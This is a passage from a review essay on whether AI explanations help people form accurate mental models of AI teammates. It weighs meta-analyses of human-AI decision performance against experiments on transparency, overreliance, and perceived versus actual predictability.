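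They separate objective understanding, which researchers test with tasks such as forward simulation, from subjective, or perceived, understanding. By this classification, 25 of the papers measured objective understanding, 22 measured subjective understanding, and only nine measured both.

Some of the papers compared explanations with no explanation. For subjective understanding, Rong and colleagues list eight papers that found a benefit and three that found none or mixed results. For objective understanding, they list eight and seven, with four papers in both groups because they found a benefit in one test or for one kind of explanation but not another. For trust, they list nine in each group. The counts are small, but they suggest that explanations increase people's sense of understanding more reliably than their ability to predict a model. Rong and colleagues also note that subjective and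 objective measures of understanding often disagree when researchers take both.

The results for objective understanding vary within each kind of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | Understanding improved | No improvement, or a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Readable models, such as linear models | Two studies, and a third when people had to alter an input to change the output | One study found no difference from an opaque model |
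| Feature attributions | LIME with tabular data; feature importance in another study | LIME with text in two studies; SHAP, with a decline, in one |
| Saliency maps | One study with images; another for spotting bias and identifying the model's strategy | The second of those studies, for predicting failures; one on questions about images; one with a decline for a mix of methods |
| Counterfactuals | One study; another, with audio, when extra cues came with them | The audio study, without the cues |
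| Prototypes, Anchors rules and concepts | None | One study for each |

Most entries rest on one or two experiments with different models and tasks, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the methods. The data and the test seem to matter about as much as the kind of explanation. LIME helped people with tabular data but not with text. In one study, readable models helped people when they had to change the model's output, but not when they had to predict it (forward simulation).

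Many of the 97 papers compared explanations only with one another. Rong and colleagues object that one explanation will always come out best in such a comparison, even if people would have done at least as well with no explanation. Studies that assigned each person to a single condition usually had at least 30 participants and sometimes more than 1,000, but one study had 14 doctors and another had five radiologists. Tests of objective understanding most often involved finance or image classification.

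The review is less useful on AI teammates. Rong and colleagues define human-AI performance for settings where the AI makes predictions and a person makes the final decision, so the AI acts as an adviser. Their sample does include the house-building study. They list it under trust and performance but not understanding, although it also tested situation awareness.

### Surveys of human-autonomy teams

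Kong and colleagues compared 30 earlier surveys of XAI and found that 24 did not cover human-autonomy teaming. Only one covered using language models to generate explanations. Their survey covers interfaces through which operators and autonomous systems explain themselves to each other, with applications in healthcare, transport and digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems).

Kong and colleagues describe designing such an interface as a cycle. The designer first identifies the users and their needs. Pilots and operators of military systems can use technical detail that would confuse an ordinary user, while developers and regulators have different needs. The designer then decides whether the interface should mainly support a task or improve the user's experience. Next, the designer produces the explanations and chooses how to present them, including how far the interface adapts to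 the user and whether it relies on pictures, text or speech. Finally, the designer evaluates the model, the effects on the user and the team's results.

Information flows both ways in this framework. The system monitors the operator's behaviour to infer their intentions and adapt its explanations. Kong and colleagues think this matters especially for systems that can overrule people. In "soft protection", the system warns the operator of a hazard and explains it, but the operator can ignore the warning. In "hard protection", the system acts by itself to prevent a dangerous action, which may surprise someone who does not know that it can.

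Kong and colleagues expect explainable interfaces to improve understanding, communication and coordination. But they say they based their synthesis on the 30 earlier surveys, and most of those did not cover teams. Much of the evidence for the framework therefore comes from research on people who were not working in a team with the AI. The framework is useful for deciding what to measure in a team, but much less useful as evidence that explanations help operators predict their AI teammates.

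### Reviews of how researchers measure mental models and reliance

Sanchez and colleagues draw on a 2026 review of 88 empirical studies of people's mental models of AI, and group the methods for studying them into four families:

- interviews and written questions led by the researcher
- accounts led by the participant, such as thinking aloud or teach-back
- structured judgements, such as comprehension scales and prediction tests
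- things that participants make or arrange, such as drawings and sorted cards

The third family of methods includes both a scale on which people rate their own comprehension and a test of whether they can predict the system, so two studies could use methods from the same family and still measure different outcomes. Researchers also use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory", which makes the relevant studies hard to collect. The results of an interview and a drawing would be hard to average, which may be one reason meta-analyses have concentrated on decisions.

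Reliance is easier to observe because researchers can record whether a person accepted each piece of advice and whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) began with 729 search results and found only 22 papers with objective measures of appropriate reliance. It excluded papers that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds because of it. A person who accepts everything an accurate AI recommends will score well on agreement even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

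The 22 papers tried explanations and other ways of improving reliance. Raees and Papangelis classed the effects as positive in seven papers, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the papers used novices, so their results may be weak evidence about trained operators. The papers also defined appropriate reliance in three ways, which makes this rough tally hard to interpret.

### What explanations add to people's decisions

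Meta-analyses need a common unit because the experiments they combine use different tests and scoring systems. Most of those on human-AI decisions use Hedges' g:

g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups, and s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. J is a correction for small samples and is slightly below 1. If s is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about five points, and a g of 0.1 is about one point.

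Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled nine articles on classification tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the exercise with 27. Both made two comparisons, with the 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

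| Meta-analysis | Explained AI advice against no AI | Explained AI advice against AI advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People with explained advice did clearly better than people with no help, but the second comparison suggests that nearly all of the gain came from the advice itself. The two estimates of what explanations add are almost the same. Only Haag's is statistically significant, mainly because Haag had 7,706 participants for this comparison, while Schemmer and colleagues had 999 observations.

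Even Haag's small effect may be an overestimate. The estimate was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment, but 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

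Explanations could help in some settings and do harm in others even if their average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The largest benefit in their sample, 1.36, came from an experiment with 15 people in the explanation group. They also counted an AI's stated confidence as an explanation, which many researchers would not. Haag found less variation, most of which came from five unusual results.

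*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments to test whether a person working with an AI outperforms the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23), though it did better than the person alone (g = 0.64). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance relative to the AI alone (g = −0.54).

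Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference, and they suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention. Their evidence for this advice is weaker than Haag's because they compared results with and without explanations across many experiments that also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems, while Haag compared groups within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge having too few studies to detect whether explanations help only in combination with something else, such as a particular type of AI.

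Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, propose that the missing factor is feedback. They re-analysed the same 370 effects and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no information about which answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 papers had a condition in which people learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people who received explanations did worse than the better of human or AI alone, with a g of −0.31. With both feedback and explanations, the estimate was 0.3.

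A plausible reason is that people who learn the correct answers can find out which explanations tend to accompany the AI's mistakes. But the positive estimate is based on only 24 effects, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies with feedback could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomize feedback.

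All four analyses measure decisions or other task results, not mental models. If an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person alone is right in 60%, someone who understands nothing about the AI can score 90% by accepting all of its advice. Another person may learn exactly which cases confuse the AI but score no higher if the test contains none of those cases. Haag excluded 15 reports because their participants had to predict the model's output, which made the results hard to compare with the rest. That was reasonable in a study of decisions, but it removed some of the most direct evidence about understanding.

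### Where the reviews agree and conflict

The reviews seem to disagree about performance. Rong and colleagues list nine papers in which explanations improved human-AI performance and three in which they did not, whereas the pooled effect on decisions is close to zero. Much of the disagreement may come from the counting method. A tally gives a paper with 30 participants the same weight as one with 1,000, and a paper that tests several explanations can count as positive if only one of them works. The pooled estimates are more trustworthy on performance, at least for classification tasks.

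The meta-analyses are not independent, so their agreement is also weaker support than it looks. Haag took some missing statistics from Schemmer and colleagues for articles that both had included, and Berger and colleagues used Vaccaro and colleagues' data. A flaw in a few widely used experiments could affect several of the pooled results.

The meta-analyses are further limited by which studies they include. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because people carry over what they learn from one condition to the next. Haag also excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task, in preparation for the next one. These exclusions make the comparisons cleaner but remove some of the settings in which a person might gradually build a mental model. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues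 studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Some AI teammates instead act without waiting for approval, and their operators often find out soon afterwards whether they predicted the AI's behavior correctly.

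## The view that explanations give people a working model of the AI

The main theoretical argument for explanations is that they help people predict what an AI will do, which the meta-analyses did not measure. Members of a good human team coordinate by predicting each other's actions. An AI teammate is harder to predict because people often cannot see its reasons. According to this argument, if the AI disclosed its reasons, people could form an accurate mental model of it and use that model to anticipate its actions, catch its errors and decide who should do what.

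Most of the researchers who hold this view work in human factors. Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and their colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory built the SAT model of transparency on it, and the psychologist Joseph Lyons proposed a similar scheme in 2013. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes Lyons's scheme, in which a robot should convey its purpose, its current task, how it reaches decisions, how it senses its surroundings and what it has understood about the person. Within XAI, DARPA's programme and Hoffman and colleagues' hypothesis about good explanations share this assumption. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reduces the argument to a causal chain from explainable AI, through mutual adaptation, to shared mental models.

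### From human teams to AI teammates

The full argument makes five claims, and the evidence for them comes from different places:

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| People with compatible mental models predict each other better, so their teams perform better | Studies of human teams only |
| The same is true when one of the teammates is an AI | Mostly extrapolation from human teams |
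| People cannot see an AI's reasons for themselves | The design of modern AI systems |
| Disclosing the reasons gives people an accurate mental model | A few experiments with AI agents |
| The model helps people predict the AI, catch its errors and divide the work | Experiments with AI agents for catching errors; mainly human teams for dividing the work |

The psychologists Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed shared mental models to study how teams train. Later research, including a meta-analysis, linked the quality of these models to team performance. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen's group use these findings to guide the design of interfaces for AI agents. They want an agent to disclose facts about the task and also about the teamwork, such as who is responsible for what and how one member's job depends on another's.

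Human teammates can question and adjust to each other, but an AI that displays its reasons may do neither. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* accepts the evidence from human teams, but finds it unclear how shared mental models differ when a teammate is an AI, under what conditions they form, and how to measure them.

The effect of an explanation also depends on how mental models change. Some researchers believe that they change in spurts, when someone presents a replacement. If so, one good explanation could correct a mistaken model. Endsley has concluded that they develop gradually, which suggests that a person would need many explanations or a lot of practice.

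Chen's group give an example of how disclosure could help someone catch an error. An agent tells its operator that its plan accounts for three constraints. The operator knows, perhaps from an intelligence report that the agent has not seen, that one of them is unimportant, and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the disclosure, the operator might not have realised that a better plan was possible. Chen's group also cite a study of flight planning in which 36% of the people who saw a poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves chose it.

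However, the operator in this example needs to understand only one plan, and could correct it without being able to predict what the agent will do tomorrow. An experiment in which people catch more errors may therefore show that disclosure works, but not that it gave anyone a lasting mental model.

### When each kind of information helps

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability gives the logic or reasons behind an action or recommendation, usually afterwards.

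The committee expects the display and explanations to help at different moments because explanations take time and attention to absorb. It thinks that in fast-moving situations, people's decisions will depend mainly on the display, while explanations will improve the mental models they bring to later situations. When people have time to read before they decide, both can affect the decision directly. In the house-building game, a message that the partner is about to mine stone would help the builder immediately, while the partner's decision tree would be more useful between games, when the builder has time to study it.

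The National Academies committee, which had military operations in mind, thinks learning systems increase the need for both. Such a system can change its behaviour as it learns, and developers can update even a traditional system remotely with little notice to its operator. The operator's mental model, formed in training, may then be out of date. The committee therefore wants research on how to tell operators quickly that an AI's behaviour has changed and in what way.

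Researchers who accept all this still disagree about when to give operators information about the AI. Endsley and the US Air Force have argued that outdated mental models make real-time displays more important, because operators will be less able to predict what the AI will do next. Others, including the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller, believe that operators in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI while it works, so disclosure has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. The committee left the question to future research.

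In a review of 15 studies cited by the committee, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that display transparency helps people who are "out of the loop", meaning they have lost track of what an automated system is doing. But the committee also found that studies of transparency vary widely in the information they display, so it is hard to tell which information helps. Some of the displays include the agent's reasoning, which is a kind of explanation by the committee's definition.

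### Approving plans for unmanned vehicles

Both the committee and Chen's group rely on an experiment of this kind, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Chen and Barnes took part in the research, so it is not an independent test of their model. College students played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an AI agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup, and the student chose between them. The student had to consider the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and messages from the commander and from intelligence.

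Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the screen showed only the basic plans. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart of factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level, because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

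Bhaskara reports the following results (the figures for the basic plan are worked out from the increases):

| | Basic plan | Reasoning added | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the preferred plan when it was right | About 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | About 55% | 67% | 81% |

Since the agent was right in five out of eight missions, these rates mean that the students' share of correct choices rose from about 68% to 86%. Students who saw only the basic plans did little better than someone who always accepted the preferred plan, who would have scored 62.5%. The information about uncertainty mainly helped students reject bad plans and did not significantly change how often they accepted good ones.

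The students trusted the agent's decisions more at the highest level of transparency than at the lowest, but trust at the middle level did not differ significantly from either. The agent's reasoning therefore improved performance without clearly increasing trust. The students' trust in how the agent analysed information did not change, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because that information was always accurate. Neither workload nor response time rose with transparency. When Kimberly Stowers and other members of Chen's group repeated the study with a slightly different interface, performance was again best at the highest level and workload did not rise, but people took longer to respond.

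The experiment is good evidence that disclosure can help people judge an agent's plans, but much weaker evidence that it improves their mental models of the agent. Bhaskara reviewed five studies of transparency, including this one, and objected that none had tested whether the operator's mental model improved, even though the theory depends on it. In this experiment, nobody asked the students to predict what the agent would recommend next. A student who read that the agent was unsure about fog could have checked the messages again without learning anything about how the agent plans.

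Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness. Participants watched for threats in a simulated environment and monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation to ask about the robot's status, its reasoning and what would happen next. Participants answered the questions about its reasoning and what would happen next better when the display included the robot's predictions than when it showed only its status and reasons. Adding uncertainty did not help further. These questions come closer to testing a mental model, but the most successful display also showed the robot's predicted use of resources, so participants may have just remembered what they had read.

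Later research on shipping offers some support. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, but not mental workload, when people supervised autonomous collision avoidance.

Even supporters of disclosure acknowledge that more is not always better. Chen's group describe an experiment in which an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people chose better routes and were less complacent. When it also said how old the fog report was, the benefit disappeared. The researchers suspect that people found the extra detail hard to interpret.

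### Scoring people's models of a game-playing agent

In the DARPA-funded study *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues measured mental models directly. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants studied an agent that controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent chose which object to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

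The participants first predicted what the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did, along with the explanation for their group:

- One group saw saliency maps, which marked the objects that most affected the agent's estimates of future reward. To make them, the software altered each object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much the estimates changed.
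- A second group saw reward bars, a chart of reward decomposition with six types of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort.
- A third group saw both.
- A control group saw neither.

After the last decision, everyone described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers scored these descriptions on four ideas, worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and took some off for misconceptions. Two researchers separately scored a fifth of the answers and agreed on about 90% of their judgements. One of them then scored the rest.

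Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, or roughly 0.74 standard deviations, far larger than the effect of explanations on decisions in the meta-analyses. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who did not. The benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

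Some of this improvement may have come from people repeating what the tutorial told them. It said that the bars showed the score the agent expected in future, so anyone who remembered this could write that the agent was trying to maximise its score.

A flaw in the agent provides better evidence for the view. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its friends at random and learned to predict the resulting penalties. After training, it avoided attacking friends if it had any other option, but its estimates still included those penalties. This would have been very hard to notice by watching the agent play. Eight participants described the flaw, and all eight were among the half or so who had seen the reward bars, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Explanations can evidently reveal things about an agent that are hard to see in its behaviour, although roughly seven in eight of the people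 who saw the bars did not mention the flaw.

The predictions were less encouraging. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate of the four and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these points, a control participant correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant who had seen both explanations tried to combine several factors and got it wrong. The bars did seem to help when the map had enemy tanks, which the agent ignored unless a tank was the only enemy. But Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the session.

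The people who could describe the agent best were therefore not reliably the best at predicting what it would do. They may have learned which factors influenced the agent's choices without learning how it weighed them against each other. People who saw reward bars also rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

### Watching an agent is not the same as working with it

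The most serious objection to this evidence is that hardly anyone in these experiments acted alongside the AI. Mercado and colleagues' students approved or rejected one plan at a time. Anderson and colleagues' participants watched the agent and had at least eight minutes for each decision. Nothing they did could affect the tank's next move, so they had no need to learn how the agent responds to a person. The builder in the Minecraft game has to learn that while also building a house. The experiments also provide little evidence about dividing the work, because the researchers had already fixed who did what.

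Defenders of the view can reply that people who work with AI agents often do have the job of approving plans. Chen's group describe the agent in Mercado and colleagues' study as the "planner" and the person as the "decider", and note that a human operator often has final authority, especially in the military. This is a fair defence of the experiments as studies of supervision, but it does not show that the results apply to a teammate that acts without waiting for approval.

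For closer teamwork, Chen's group proposed a two-way extension of the SAT model, in which the person can correct the agent's goals, reasoning and predictions or explain their own. They hoped this would also reduce information overload, because people could tell the agent what they need to know. But they acknowledged that the benefit of disclosure by the human "remains to be seen".

The National Academies committee's distinction suggests a better reply. If explanations mainly build mental models for later use, it is reasonable to let people study them at leisure, as Anderson and colleagues did. The experiment then needs a second stage where the same people work with the agent at full speed, without the explanations. If they anticipate the agent and coordinate with it better than people who spent the same time practising, the explanations have given them a usable model.

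## The view that explanations persuade more than they inform

Someone who has time to study an AI's explanations may become more confident but no better at predicting what it will do. Some researchers think this happens often, because people take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. On this view, people then agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right, and overestimate how well they understand it.

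The view combines a claim about reliance with a claim about understanding. Researchers test the first by counting how often people accept wrong advice with and without an explanation. They test the second by comparing how well people say they understand a system with how well they can predict its behavior.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspected that earlier experiments had made explanations look better than they were. In all eight studies they tabulated, people did better with an AI and its explanations than alone, but the AI would have done better still on its own, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it blindly.

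Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers decided whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions.

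A control group worked alone. Everyone else saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and most also saw an explanation. The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or a human expert, and those for the exam were short written arguments. Some explanations supported only the AI's first choice, while others also supported its second.

With beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence score raised this to 89%, which was better than the person or the AI alone. When highlights explaining the AI's first choice were added, accuracy was 88%. In all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence score.

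The averages don't show that, for beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's first choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. If an AI is right 84% of the time, one extra point of agreement when it is right offsets about five extra points of agreement when it is wrong. An operator's overall score could therefore stay level while the operator became noticeably worse at catching the AI's errors.

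On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews, and participants found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less, despite the explanations.

Better explanations were more popular but no more useful. With beer reviews, 70% of people who saw an expert's highlights, adapted to the AI's confidence, said the AI had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The people who saw the highlights were no more accurate.

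The comparison is demanding because people can already use a confidence score to judge when to be suspicious. The experiment shows that explanations added nothing to such a score, but it doesn't show that they would be useless to someone without one.

### Later experiments on reliance

Some later work fits the same pattern. Paterakis and colleagues describe research with non-experts in which explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong, without significantly improving their performance.

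Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
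|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, whereas the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

The same researchers found the opposite with exam questions of the kind Bansal and colleagues had used. They gave 80 people an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%. The explanations led people to accept more of the AI's right answers (89% against 62.5%) and correct more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Persuasion alone cannot explain why they corrected more wrong answers. The result shows that explanations do not always make people worse at catching mistakes, though each group had only 20 people, and even with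 explanations they failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The claim about understanding draws on psychology research that predates explainable AI. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as crossbows, and natural phenomena such as tides. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain them in detail. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for causal systems than for facts, procedures or the plots of films, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they know the capital of a country but not whether their explanation of a machine is complete.

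One suggested cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together. Feature attributions seem likely to encourage this mistake. For example, the two wood-fetching agents described earlier had identical attribution bars but followed different rules.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people who saw SHAP values. Participants played private lenders using an AI that predicted whether borrowers would default. A table showed 16 loan requests, with each entry shaded red or blue according to whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could load new requests or invent their own to see the AI's predictions. The researchers supervised 40 people by video call and ran a longer version online with 107 others.

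The participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant that they also understood the effects of particular values and how these might interact. The average ratings were:

| Stage | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
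| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the supervised group 2.85. Guessing would have produced about 1.9. The participants had therefore learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested. Writing a description significantly lowered the supervised group's ratings. The online group, who spent less time on the description, remained confident until they saw their results.

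However, everyone saw the explanations before answering the questions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have predicted the AI any worse without them. Some of the final drop may also come from disappointment at a low score on a hard test. The clearest evidence for the persuasion view is the online group's first increase, from 4.33 to 4.75, though some of that may be due to extra time with the system.

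### Feeling able to predict an AI

Ratings of understanding are hard to compare with a test of prediction because people may mean different things by "understand". Schuff, Adel and Vu therefore developed a questionnaire about prediction in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026). People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether people have seen enough of the system, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they can predict it in practice.

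Schuff and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 200 people, using a simple program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words, so it made systematic mistakes with phrases such as "wasn't good". Participants studied 20 of its decisions and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each word mattered, either as highlighting on the text or as a bar chart. Two further groups also saw no explanations, and for them the program added random noise to its word scores.

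People's sense that they could predict the program had almost no simple correlation with how well they did so (r = 0.05). Explanations and noise also had different effects:

- People who saw highlighting felt more able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts of the same information, but their predictions were no better.
- Noise made people's predictions worse, but they did not feel less able to predict the program, even though the 20 examples included repeated sentences to reveal any inconsistency.

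A statistical model that took account of trust and other factors did show a modest link between feeling able to predict the program and actually doing so. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less well.

The results are good evidence that perceived predictability can differ from actual predictability, but weaker evidence that explanations inflate perceived predictability. Perceived predictability was clearly higher with highlighting than with bar charts, but not clearly higher than with no explanation, so the charts may have lowered people's confidence. Trust was also lower with highlighting than with no explanation, which fits poorly with the idea that people read explanations as a sign of competence. The displays showed how much each word mattered but not whether it counted for or against the review, which limited how much people could learn from them.

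### What an explanation can add to a decision

Explanations often fail to improve decisions. Persuasion may be one reason, but another may be that the explanations contain no information people need. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to calculate how much an explanation could help in a given task.

Suppose a person has to decide whether a hotel review is fake. Let s be the truth, a the person's decision and u(a, s) the score for that decision. For someone who sees information v and uses it perfectly, the average score is

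R(v) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

The inner part is the expected score of the best decision after seeing a particular v, and the outer average runs over everything the person might see. Now let x be the review, ŷ the AI's prediction and z the explanation. A method such as LIME computes z from x and ŷ, so z cannot contain anything about the truth that was not already in them. It follows that

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

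An ideal reader would therefore gain nothing from the explanation, because the highlighted words were already in the review. An explanation can help real readers by pointing to something they missed or making it easier to use. The room for improvement is R(x) − R(h), where h represents the decisions people make without the explanation. No explanation can help much if this difference is small, and even when it is large, an explanation can fail because people cannot use it.

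Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The other was Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy when people saw an explanation, in percentage points:

| Task | Explanation | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights from LIME | +10 | +7 to +13 |
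| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | +4 to +11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random highlights | +7 | +3 to +10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | All include zero |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | All include zero except one, at −3 to −1 |

People were bad at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value of the available information, so explanations could have added a lot. With beer and book reviews, most explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment. They recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing.

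The random highlights are harder to explain in this way. They carry no information about whether a review is fake, yet they produced most of the benefit of the real ones. Persuasion may be the reason. According to Bansal and colleagues' table of earlier studies, people working alone in Lai and Tan's experiment were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so if highlights of any kind made people agree with the AI more, that alone would have raised accuracy. Random highlights might also have made people read more carefully. Only about three of the ten points can be attributed to the content of the real highlights, and even that difference is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

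### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reply that people choose whether to overrely on an AI based on the effort involved. They can accept the AI's answer, which takes no work, check its reasoning, or solve the problem themselves. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving. If checking takes about as much work as solving, many people will simply accept the AI's answer.

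In a made-up example, a right answer is worth 10 points and the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earns 8 points on average. Effort subtracts 1 point for solving an easy maze, 5 for solving a hard one, 0.5 for checking a path drawn on the maze, and 3 for checking written directions. Checking always reveals whether the AI is wrong, and if it is, the person solves the maze alone and gets it right.

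| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check the explanation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, no explanation | 8 | 9 | – | Solve |
| Hard maze, no explanation | 8 | 5 | – | Accept |
| Hard maze, path drawn on it | 8 | 5 | 8.5 | Check |
| Hard maze, written directions | 8 | 5 | 6 | Accept |

The 8.5 is 10 points, minus 0.5 for checking, minus a one-in-five chance of having to spend 5 on solving the maze. In general, checking beats accepting when

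(1 − p)(V − c) > k

where p is the AI's accuracy, V the value of a right answer, c the cost of solving and k the cost of checking. People should therefore check more when more is at stake and less when the AI is more accurate. If this AI were right 95% of the time, accepting would earn 9.5 points and checking the drawn path only 9.25, so the occasional error would go through.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. Drawing the path on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not in smaller ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none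 of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

These findings suggest another reading of Bansal and colleagues' results. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that the reviews were too easy for explanations to save any work, while the arguments about exam questions were too hard to check. Cohen and colleagues' exam result complicates this reading, because the language model's explanations were also written arguments, yet they helped people catch errors. Participants rated them clearer than the expert's explanations, so the model's may have been easier to check.

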